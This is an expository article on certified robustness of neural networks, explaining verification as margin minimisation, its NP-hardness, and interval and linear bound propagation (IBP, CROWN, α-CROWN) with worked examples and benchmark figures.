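# Certified robustness of neural networks: how bounds are propagated, what they cost, and how they differ from empirical defences

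## What a robustness certificate says

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning that seeks mathematical proofs about how neural networks behave when their inputs change slightly. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated set can alter the network's decision. The field grew out of a 2014 paper in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that carefully chosen alterations, too small for a person to notice, could make image classifiers that were highly accurate on ordinary pictures assign the wrong class. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

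The first defences were empirical. Their designers attacked the network with known methods and counted the inputs it still classified correctly, so the count depended on the attacker's skill. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes defences that looked successful when published but later failed against a new class of attack. A certificate does not depend on any attack, because it covers every point in the set, including points no attack has tried.

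### Scores, margins and the verification problem

A classifier receives a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, computes a score for every class, and chooses the class with the highest score. It computes these scores in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. Most work on certificates concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write a whole layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i holds the weights and B_i the constants. Because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the network is piecewise linear. The input space splits into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

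A robustness claim must specify its perturbation set, the changed inputs it covers. This is usually every point within a distance ε of the original input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any one input number, so the set is a box in which every pixel value may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the set is a ball. For colour images, a common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between a pixel's darkest and brightest value. Neither norm captures what people perceive as similar, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defends such sets, called norm balls, because they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

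The margin of an input is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the decision is correct while the margin is positive. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the verification problem as a minimisation. One looks for the lowest margin anywhere in the perturbation set,

m* = min m(x′) over all x′ in the perturbation set,

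and checks its sign. If m* is positive, no point of the set changes the decision.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following function is the margin of a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of three ReLUs:

m(x1, x2) = 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1)

At the point (0, 0) the margin is 1.5. The perturbation set is the box |x1|, |x2| ≤ 1, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around that point.

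Take x1 ≥ 0 first, so that the last ReLU equals x1. If |x2| ≤ x1, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 is negative, the first two ReLUs add up to 2x1, and the margin is 1.5 − 2x1 + x1 = 1.5 − x1. If |x2| > x1, only one of the two sums is positive. It equals x1 + |x2|, and the margin is 1.5 − |x2|. Both cases fit one formula:

m(x1, x2) = 1.5 − max(x1, |x2|) for x1 ≥ 0

When x1 is negative, the last ReLU is zero and the first two together contribute max(0, |x2| − |x1|), so the margin is never lower than at the mirror-image point (−x1, x2). The exact minimum over the box is therefore 0.5, reached at points including (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a box of radius r, the minimum is 1.5 − r, so the decision holds for every ℓ∞ radius below 1.5, with a tie at exactly 1.5.

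The case analysis worked because there were few cases. Three ReLUs have eight on–off combinations, but only six occupy a region of the plane here, because x1 is the average of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 and so cannot be negative when both are positive, or positive when both are negative. Larger networks have too many cases to check this way. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072.

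### Bounds from above and below

An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum margin m*, even when the exact minimum is unknown. It searches the perturbation set for a point with a low margin, and the margin m(x′) of any point x′ it finds is at least m*. A point with a negative margin is a counterexample to robustness, but finding only positive margins leaves open whether a counterexample exists. In the example network, an attack that tries (0.6, 0.2) finds a margin of 0.9, well above the true minimum of 0.5. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the loss step by step inside the perturbation set, and can give an even looser bound. If it starts at (−0.5, 0), it stays there with a margin of 1.5, because the margin is constant in that region and the gradient is zero.

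A verifier works from the other side. It computes a number L that is guaranteed to lie at or below m*, typically by means of a relaxation: a simpler set or function that encloses the true one. If L is positive, so is m*, and the computation is a certificate. If L is negative, the input may still be robust, since the enclosing set may contain outputs that no input in the box produces. The two methods bracket the answer:

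L ≤ m* ≤ m(x′)

Over a whole test set these inequalities become an ordering of percentages. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at radius ε. Every such input has m* > 0, so it also counts towards the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which m* really is positive. An input with m* > 0 survives any attack within the set, so it counts in turn towards attack accuracy, the share that stays correct after a named attack has searched the set. Hence

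certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The middle term is usually too hard to compute. Tjeng and colleagues computed it for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one version trained for each of four ℓ∞ radii. The table converts their error rates into accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The certified figures come from an earlier relaxation by Kolter and Wong.

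| Radius ε | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy (relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At radius 0.1, the attack and the relaxation differ by less than two percentage points, so either gives a good enough estimate. At 0.4, the attack overstates the network's robustness by almost 10 points and the relaxation understates it by more than 13. Which error is larger depends on the network, the attack and the verifier, but the direction of each error does not.

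### Sound, complete, unknown

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case with either a certificate or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returned "unknown" for every input would be sound. An incomplete verifier is more useful the less often it returns "unknown" on robust inputs.

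Complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they run out of time, and this result is not evidence for or against robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual competition reflects this in its scoring. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, since it can produce the violating input and anyone can run the network on it.

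The undecided share can be large. One of the competition's benchmarks uses six networks trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, had 1,000 seconds for each test image. On a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), it certified 60.28% of images at radius 2/255 and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. On a narrower network of the same type, it certified 66.04% and left 6.58% undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

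### How hard the exact problem is

Katz and colleagues argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence for a "yes" answer can be checked quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) accepted the claim but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

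The argument for hardness starts from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables to satisfy a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. The network has one input per variable, ranging over [0, 1], and one hidden layer. For each variable, two ReLUs compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which reaches its maximum of ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. For each clause, another ReLU computes a penalty, which is 1 if all three alternatives are false and 0 if at least one is true. The output y is the sum of the variable terms minus the penalties. It can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, which requires the formula to have a solution.

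This becomes a robustness question if we treat n/2 − y as a margin. The inputs fill the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½), where the margin is n/2. The minimum margin over the ball, m*, is positive exactly when the formula has no solution. A method that could always determine the sign of m* quickly could therefore be used to decide 3-SAT quickly.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a bad input and checking it, but they didn't show that such an input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off. Fixing that pattern leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. The longer version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange,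 2022), extends the proof of membership in NP to every piecewise linear activation function.

The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving robustness is the complementary problem, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several versions of the ℓ∞ robustness question are coNP-complete. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but a certificate must prove robustness, and some true robustness claims have no short proof unless NP = coNP.

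The hardness of exact verification does not depend on finely tuned weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports Soltanalian's result that the problem stays hard when independent random noise is added to every parameter of the network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

These results apply only to exact answers in the worst case. They rule out a complete verifier that is fast on every network. Sound verifiers can still be fast if they sometimes return "unknown", and complete ones can still be fast on many networks that people train in practice. Katz and colleagues proved properties of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each, although a naive solver would have to check up to 2^300 combinations of on and off ReLUs.

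In practice, the total number of ReLUs matters less than the number of unstable ones, whose input can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. The others are linear over that set. Tjeng and colleagues needed 46 seconds per image to verify a network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which about 312 were unstable on average. A network with 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. The small network was also harder to verify because the verifier could not rule out any of the nine rival classes in advance.

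### What one certificate covers

A certificate applies only to one input, one network and one perturbation set. In the example network, the decision at (0, 0) holds for every ℓ∞ radius below 1.5, but at (1, 0) the margin starts at 0.5 and the decision holds only for radii below 0.5. The proof also no longer applies after retraining. If retraining lowers the constant from 1.5 to 0.9, the minimum over the original box falls to −0.1. A proof for an ℓ∞ box does not cover a rotated image that lies outside the box. A certificate by itself shows only that the decision stays the same, not that it is right, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*.

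Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a robustness certificate. Correctness can be checked because the test inputs are labelled. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, a certified accuracy of 60.28% means that 6,028 of the 10,000 test images meet both conditions, each with its own certificate. Those certificates don't cover new images, and each new image needs its own run of the verifier.

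## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method in common use for computing a lower bound L on the margin. It starts from the perturbation set at the input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that contains every value each neuron can take. The final step gives an interval for the margin, and L is its lower end.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) comes from program analysis. Ramon Moore developed arithmetic on intervals in a 1966 book, and in 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on descriptions of whole sets of values instead of on single values. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that the classical descriptions suit neural networks poorly, because networks have many nonlinear steps and usually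 no loops. In 2018 Timon Gehr and colleagues built AI2, a verifier that applies abstract interpretation to networks, and Matthew Mirman, Gehr and Martin Vechev used bounds from abstract interpretation during training in a system called DiffAI. In the same year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that plain intervals, which take the least computation, could outperform more elaborate bounds when used in training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the strongest methods for training certifiable networks still rely on IBP.

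### The algorithm

IBP describes a box by its centre μ and its radius r, each a list with one entry per neuron. For an ℓ∞ perturbation set, μ is the original input and every entry of r is ε. An affine layer, which computes Wv + b from its input v, turns this box into a new one:

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why the new box is large enough, take any point v in the old one. Its entry j differs from μ_j by at most r_j, which moves output i by at most |W_ij| r_j. Summing over j, output i moves by at most entry i of |W|r. The bound is also exact for any one neuron, because the neuron reaches it at the corner of the old box where each input is at its upper end if its weight is positive and at its lower end if its weight is negative.

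To pass an interval through the activation function, IBP first computes its two ends, l = μ − r and u = μ + r. The ReLU never decreases, so l ≤ z ≤ u implies ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u), and IBP only needs to apply the function to the ends. The same holds for other increasing functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. The centre for the next layer is half the sum of the new ends, and the radius is half their difference.

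IBP is sound because its final interval contains every margin that a point in the perturbation set can produce. The input box contains the whole set, and each layer's box contains every output the layer can produce from the previous box.

An ordinary forward pass multiplies by W once per layer. IBP needs two products, Wμ and |W|r, and applies the activation function twice, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) uses a version that gives the same intervals but works with the lower and upper ends, l and u, throughout. The new lower end is W⁺l + W⁻u + b and the new upper end is W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. This version takes four products per layer.

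The margin is the difference between two scores, and bounding those scores separately can make its bound too loose. Suppose the correct score is h + 1 and the rival score is h, where h is a neuron with values in [0, 2]. The scores lie in [1, 3] and [0, 2], so subtracting the intervals gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1, although the margin is always 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer, so that h cancels before IBP bounds the margin. The formula for the example network is already in this merged form.

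IBP represents an ℓ∞ ball exactly because the ball is a box, but it must enclose an ℓ2 ball in a box before propagating bounds. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, the corners of that box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

### The example network

The first layer of the example network computes x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and x1. At radius 1 the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The new centres are all zero, and the new radii are the row sums of |W|, which are 2, 2 and 1. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the centres and radii are both 1, 1 and 0.5. The output layer has weights −1, −1 and 1 and the constant 1.5. The centre of the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0, and its radius is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

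| Quantity | IBP interval | True range over the box |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(x1) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Margin | [−2.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |

The lower bound is −2.5, so IBP returns "unknown", even though the true minimum is 0.5. For a general radius ε, the ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2ε], [0, 2ε] and [0, ε], so the lower bound is 1.5 − 2ε − 2ε + 0 = 1.5 − 4ε. IBP certifies the decision only for radii below 0.375, a quarter of the true limit of 1.5.

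### Why the bound is loose

Every interval in the table is exact except the last. The margin reaches −2.5 only if x1 + x2 = 2, x1 − x2 = 2 and ReLU(x1) = 0. The first holds only at (1, 1), the second only at (1, −1), and the third only when x1 ≤ 0. No input meets all three conditions, but the box of hidden values still includes the corner (2, 2, 0).

A box records the range of each neuron but not which values can occur together. Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so their values depend on each other, and IBP loses this dependence. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with the function x − x. It is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], as if the two copies of x could vary separately.

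The loss depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Consider these two expressions:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

The sum 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and the nested expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both equal 1 for negative x, fall to 0 at x = 1 and stay there. Over the interval [0, 2], their true range is [0, 1]. For the sum, IBP gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. For the nested expression, it gives ReLU([−1, 1]) = [0, 1], which is exact because the outer ReLU cuts off the negative values. Baader and colleagues give a similar pair of networks for this function, and IBP can certify the correct range for only one of them.

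A loose IBP interval for a hidden neuron can include both positive and negative values even when the neuron's true range has only one sign. A verifier that relies on that interval then has to treat the neuron as unstable.

### Growth with depth

The errors compound when a loose box becomes the input to another layer. Take a layer that multiplies two inputs by the matrix

H = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

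This matrix reflects the plane without changing any lengths, and applying it twice returns every point to where it started. Each row of |H| adds up to 2/√2 = √2, so if the input is the box of radius 1 around the origin, the first pass gives a box of radius √2. This is the smallest box that contains the true set, which is now a square standing on one corner, with its corners √2 from the centre. But the box also contains four triangles that no input reaches, and the next pass transforms them too. After two passes the true set is the original square again, while the IBP box has radius 2. After ten passes the IBP radius is (√2)^10 = 32 and the true radius is still 1. Putting ReLUs between the layers doesn't change these radii if the biases are large enough to keep every neuron positive.

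Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions or constants. With weight matrices W_1 to W_L and input radius ε, the radii of the smallest possible output box and of the IBP box are

smallest: |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε

where ε stands for a list with the same radius for every input. An input can affect an output along many paths through the hidden neurons. In the smallest box, positive and negative paths cancel before the signs disappear. In IBP the signs disappear first, so every path adds to the radius.

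For a two-layer linear network, the radii agree on every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Under this condition, if no weight is zero and the combined matrix is d by d, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

Mao and colleagues measure how much precision IBP loses by tightness, the radius of the smallest box divided by the IBP radius. A tightness of 1 means IBP loses nothing. In a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights, tightness falls roughly as 1 over the square root of the hidden width. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is 18 times too wide. Depth reduces tightness faster than width does, because at this width every two layers multiply it by 0.056 or less. With six layers it is at most 0.056³, and the interval is more than 5,000 times too wide.

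The tightness of IBP bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. Mao and colleagues measured tightness for very small boxes around the inputs of a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. It was 0.001 after training on PGD attacks at radius 2/255 and 0.803 after training for good IBP bounds. Gowal and colleagues found that on networks trained for good IBP bounds, IBP can come close to verifiers that need much more computation. For one MNIST network at radius 0.3, IBP alone gave a certified accuracy of 91.79%, and a solver allowed up to ten minutes of exact search per image raised this only to 91.95%.

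### What IBP can certify in principle

These results raise the question of whether a suitable network exists for every task, or whether some functions are impossible to certify with intervals. Baader and colleagues proved that intervals are enough in the following sense. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in that set,

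[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and IBP(B) is the interval that IBP computes for the network. A single point is also a box, so the network approximates f itself to within δ, as in the classical universal approximation theorem. The new part is that its IBP bounds are also accurate, for all boxes at once.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network clips its output, so the IBP error for that network is at most the height of the slice. On a given box, IBP returns exactly the full height if f lies well above the slice everywhere, and exactly zero if f lies well below it. Errors can therefore come only from the few slices near l and u.

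For any accurate network and finite test set, the images on which the network is correct and robust all have positive minimum margins, so some δ is smaller than all of them. By the theorem, there is another network that IBP certifies on all of these images. Low certified accuracy on a test set is therefore not due to a limit on what IBP-certifiable networks can represent.

The theorem shows only that such a network exists. It doesn't usefully limit the network's size or provide a way to train it. The construction lays a grid over the input space, and for a small colour image, even two grid points per dimension would make 2^3072 points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the result to other activation functions, but also showed that there is no efficient general method for constructing such networks, for any kind of relaxation.

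### What it cannot certify

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a limit on IBP using three points on a line, with 0 in the positive class and −2 and 2 in the negative class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1. However, there is no ReLU network for which IBP certifies all three points at every such radius.

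The proof starts with a network that is robust at all these radii. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, some interval strictly between them has an IBP output containing that value. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has an IBP output containing 0. Any larger interval that contains this one also has an IBP output containing 0, so the certificate for the point 0 fails at some radius below 1.

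This seems to contradict the approximation theorem, but a concrete case shows that it does not. The network

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x|, which is robust around all three points at every radius below 1. On [−ε, ε] the IBP lower bound is 1 − 2ε, so IBP certifies the point 0 only for radii below 0.5. To do better, define

s(x) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9)),

which is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises to 2 at x = 1.1 and then stays constant. The network 1 − s(x) − s(−x) makes the same decision as 1 − |x| at every input, but IBP certifies it at all three points for every radius below 0.95. A steeper step, from 0.99 to 1.01, raises the limit to 0.995.

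For any fixed radius below 1, some network has IBP certificates at that radius. The approximation theorem also provides one if δ is smaller than the margin of 1 − |x| at that radius. As the radius approaches 1, this margin shrinks to zero and falls below any fixed δ. One can always choose another network with a smaller δ, but no single network works for all radii below 1.

The limit is much stricter for networks with only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels. They show that if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, no network with one hidden layer has IBP certificates for all of them at radius α. For α = 0.5, nine points are too many. Networks with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of such points, so the limit comes from IBP rather than from the networks. It does not apply to the approximation theorem, which uses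 deeper networks.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study when the bounds can be exact. If a piecewise linear function of one input never decreases or never increases, some ReLU network computes it with exact IBP bounds on every box. No ReLU network does this for |x|. Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for |x|, but those that treat each ReLU separately cannot do so for max(x, y) on every box.

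All these theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that in floating-point arithmetic, interval bounds can exactly match the smallest and largest values of any rounded target function on every box in [−1, 1]^d, even if the target is not continuous. The argument about three points no longer applies, because a function can jump from positive to negative between neighbouring floating-point numbers without being zero.

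## Linear bound propagation

IBP certifies the example network only up to a quarter of its true radius, because it keeps one interval per neuron and discards how the neurons depend on shared inputs. Linear bound propagation keeps this dependence. It bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the input that is valid on the whole perturbation set, then minimises this function with one formula. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, a closely related version that another group developed at about the same time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls this family of methods the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

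### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

Affine layers need no approximation here, since a linear function of a linear function is linear, and neither do ReLUs that stay on or off throughout the perturbation set. An unstable ReLU does. If its input z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies on or above the graph because ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. Any such slope gives a valid lower bound, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

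The choice of α affects only how tight the result is. By default, CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is u²/2 for slope 0 and l²/2 for slope 1. DeepPoly also chooses between 0 and 1, but a worked example in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) shows that it uses slope 0 where u = |l|.

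### Substituting backwards

The computation starts at the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works back to the input:

1. Write the current lower bound as d + Σ c_i ReLU(z_i), where z_i is the input to neuron i.
2. Where c_i is positive, replace ReLU(z_i) by its lower line. Where c_i is negative, replace it by its upper line, because a larger output then means a smaller margin. The bound is now a linear function of the z_i.
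3. Replace each z_i by its definition, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the input x is left.

The result has the form m(x) ≥ a·x + d, where a is a new list of coefficients and d is a new constant. The method improves on IBP in step 3, because positive and negative paths from the same input can cancel when terms are collected. For the chain of ten reflections, with every neuron positive, backward substitution returns the exact radius of 1, while IBP returns 32.

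The last step is to find the lowest value of a·x + d in the perturbation set. For a ball of radius ε around x0 it is

ℓ∞: a·x0 + d − ε(|a_1| + |a_2| + …)

ℓ2: a·x0 + d − ε√(a_1² + a_2² + …)

Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a linear function with coefficient vector a is smallest when each input coordinate moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient. Over an ℓ2 ball, it is smallest when the input moves a distance ε in the direction of −a, so there is no need to enclose the ball in a box.

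### The example network

At radius 1 the first two ReLUs have inputs in [−2, 2], so their upper lines are

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

Both have coefficient −1 in the margin, which is why they need upper lines. The two lines sum to x1 + 2, and x2 drops out. The third ReLU has coefficient +1 and needs its lower line, αx1. Hence

m ≥ 1.5 − (x1 + 2) + αx1 = −0.5 − (1 − α)x1

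The lowest value on the box is −1.5 + α, at x1 = 1. This gives a bound of −1.5 with α = 0 and −0.5 with α = 1. Both improve on IBP's −2.5, but neither is a certificate. For a general radius ε the bound is 1.5 − (3 − α)ε, so the certified radius is 0.5 with α = 0 and 0.75 with α = 1, compared with 0.375 for IBP and a true limit of 1.5. The third ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], whose endpoints are equally far from zero. In this case CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives the better result, and DeepPoly's sets α = 0.

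For the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 stay within ±√2, so the upper lines sum to x1 + √2. With slope 1, the bound is 1.5 − √2, or about 0.09, which is positive and therefore a certificate. IBP starts from the enclosing box and still gives −2.5.

### Intermediate bounds and cost

The upper line depends on l and u, so the verifier needs an interval for the input of every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. CROWN computes these intervals with the same procedure, working layer by layer from the front of the network. It treats each hidden neuron as if it were the output and substitutes back to the input twice, once for a lower bound and once for an upper bound. In the example, this step was trivial because the first layer is affine.

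Most of the computation in linear bound propagation goes into bounding the hidden layers. Bounding a hidden layer of n neurons requires carrying n rows of coefficients back through all the earlier layers, and each step multiplies two matrices. Zhang and colleagues put the total for m layers of n neurons on the order of m²n³ operations. IBP multiplies matrices only by vectors, which takes on the order of mn² operations. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) compares DeepPoly with backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training. Backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, which is small, while DeepPoly has to start from every layer, including convolutional layers with orders of magnitude more neurons.

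In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) timed IBP and CROWN on a small MNIST classifier using one GPU. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image and CROWN took 0.25 seconds. Memory was a harder limit than time, since CROWN needed more than 12 GB for a single image on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For a larger network, they had to run CROWN on a CPU, where one image took about half an hour.

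Several shortcuts run faster but give looser bounds. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden intervals with IBP and substitutes backwards only once, from the output. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), this removes the quadratic dependence on depth and works well when the network has few outputs. On the MNIST classifier of Lyu and colleagues, CROWN-IBP took 0.011 seconds. Their own variant, which is called linear bound propagation (LBP) in a narrower sense of the term, carries linear functions of the input forwards through the network and took 0.027 seconds.

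The backward pass can also stop after p layers and use the intervals already computed there. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) varied p from zero to the full depth. Precision generally kept improving as p grew on networks with standard training, but on networks trained against PGD attacks it improved at first and then levelled off, so the remaining steps only added running time.

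### Choosing the slopes

Minimising the area around each ReLU is a heuristic, because the lines are chosen one neuron at a time without accounting for how they combine later. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that, for activation functions in general, the locally best lines may not give the tightest final bound.

A small change to the example shows how badly the rule can do. Move the centre of the box from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0), keeping the radius at 1. The input of the third ReLU now lies in [−1.1, 0.9], so the area rule switches to slope 0. The first two ReLUs have inputs in [−2.1, 1.9], and their upper lines sum to 0.95x1 + 1.995. The bound on the margin is

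m ≥ −0.495 − (0.95 − α)x1

The minimum of the lower bound is −1.35 with α = 0 and −0.55 with α = 1. The best slope is α = 0.95, where the x1 term vanishes and the bound is −0.495.

α-CROWN searches for such slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats every α in the network as a free variable between 0 and 1 and maximises the lower bound by gradient ascent. The bound is computed with ordinary matrix operations, so standard software can compute its gradient with respect to all the slopes at once. After each step, the optimiser moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest end. The bound remains sound even if the search misses the best slopes, so the user can stop the search at any time.

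This bound can be compared with that of a linear program that minimises the margin subject to both lower lines, 0 and z, and the upper line for every unstable ReLU. The three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph, so this is called the triangle relaxation. With the hidden intervals fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues found that optimising the slopes can even give a better bound than the usual linear program, because the slopes in early layers also tighten the intervals of later ones. Those intervals must stay fixed in the linear program, since treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. On a graphics processor, the gradient method can also be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

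These slopes are the α in α,β-CROWN, the competition-winning verifier mentioned earlier. The β comes from an extension for branch and bound.

### When linear bounds are looser than intervals

CROWN can give worse bounds than IBP, and often does on networks trained for good IBP bounds. For example, the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x1) has a minimum of 0.5 on −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. IBP finds this minimum exactly because it uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, which has slope 1 under its rule here. The line falls to −1 at x1 = −1, so CROWN's lower bound on the margin is −0.5.

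Lyu and colleagues proved that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which the constant lines 0 and u bound each unstable neuron. CROWN's usual upper line is never above u on the interval, so only the lower line can make CROWN looser than IBP. Setting α = 0 for every unstable neuron makes both lines at least as tight as the constant ones, so CROWN's final bound is never looser than IBP's.

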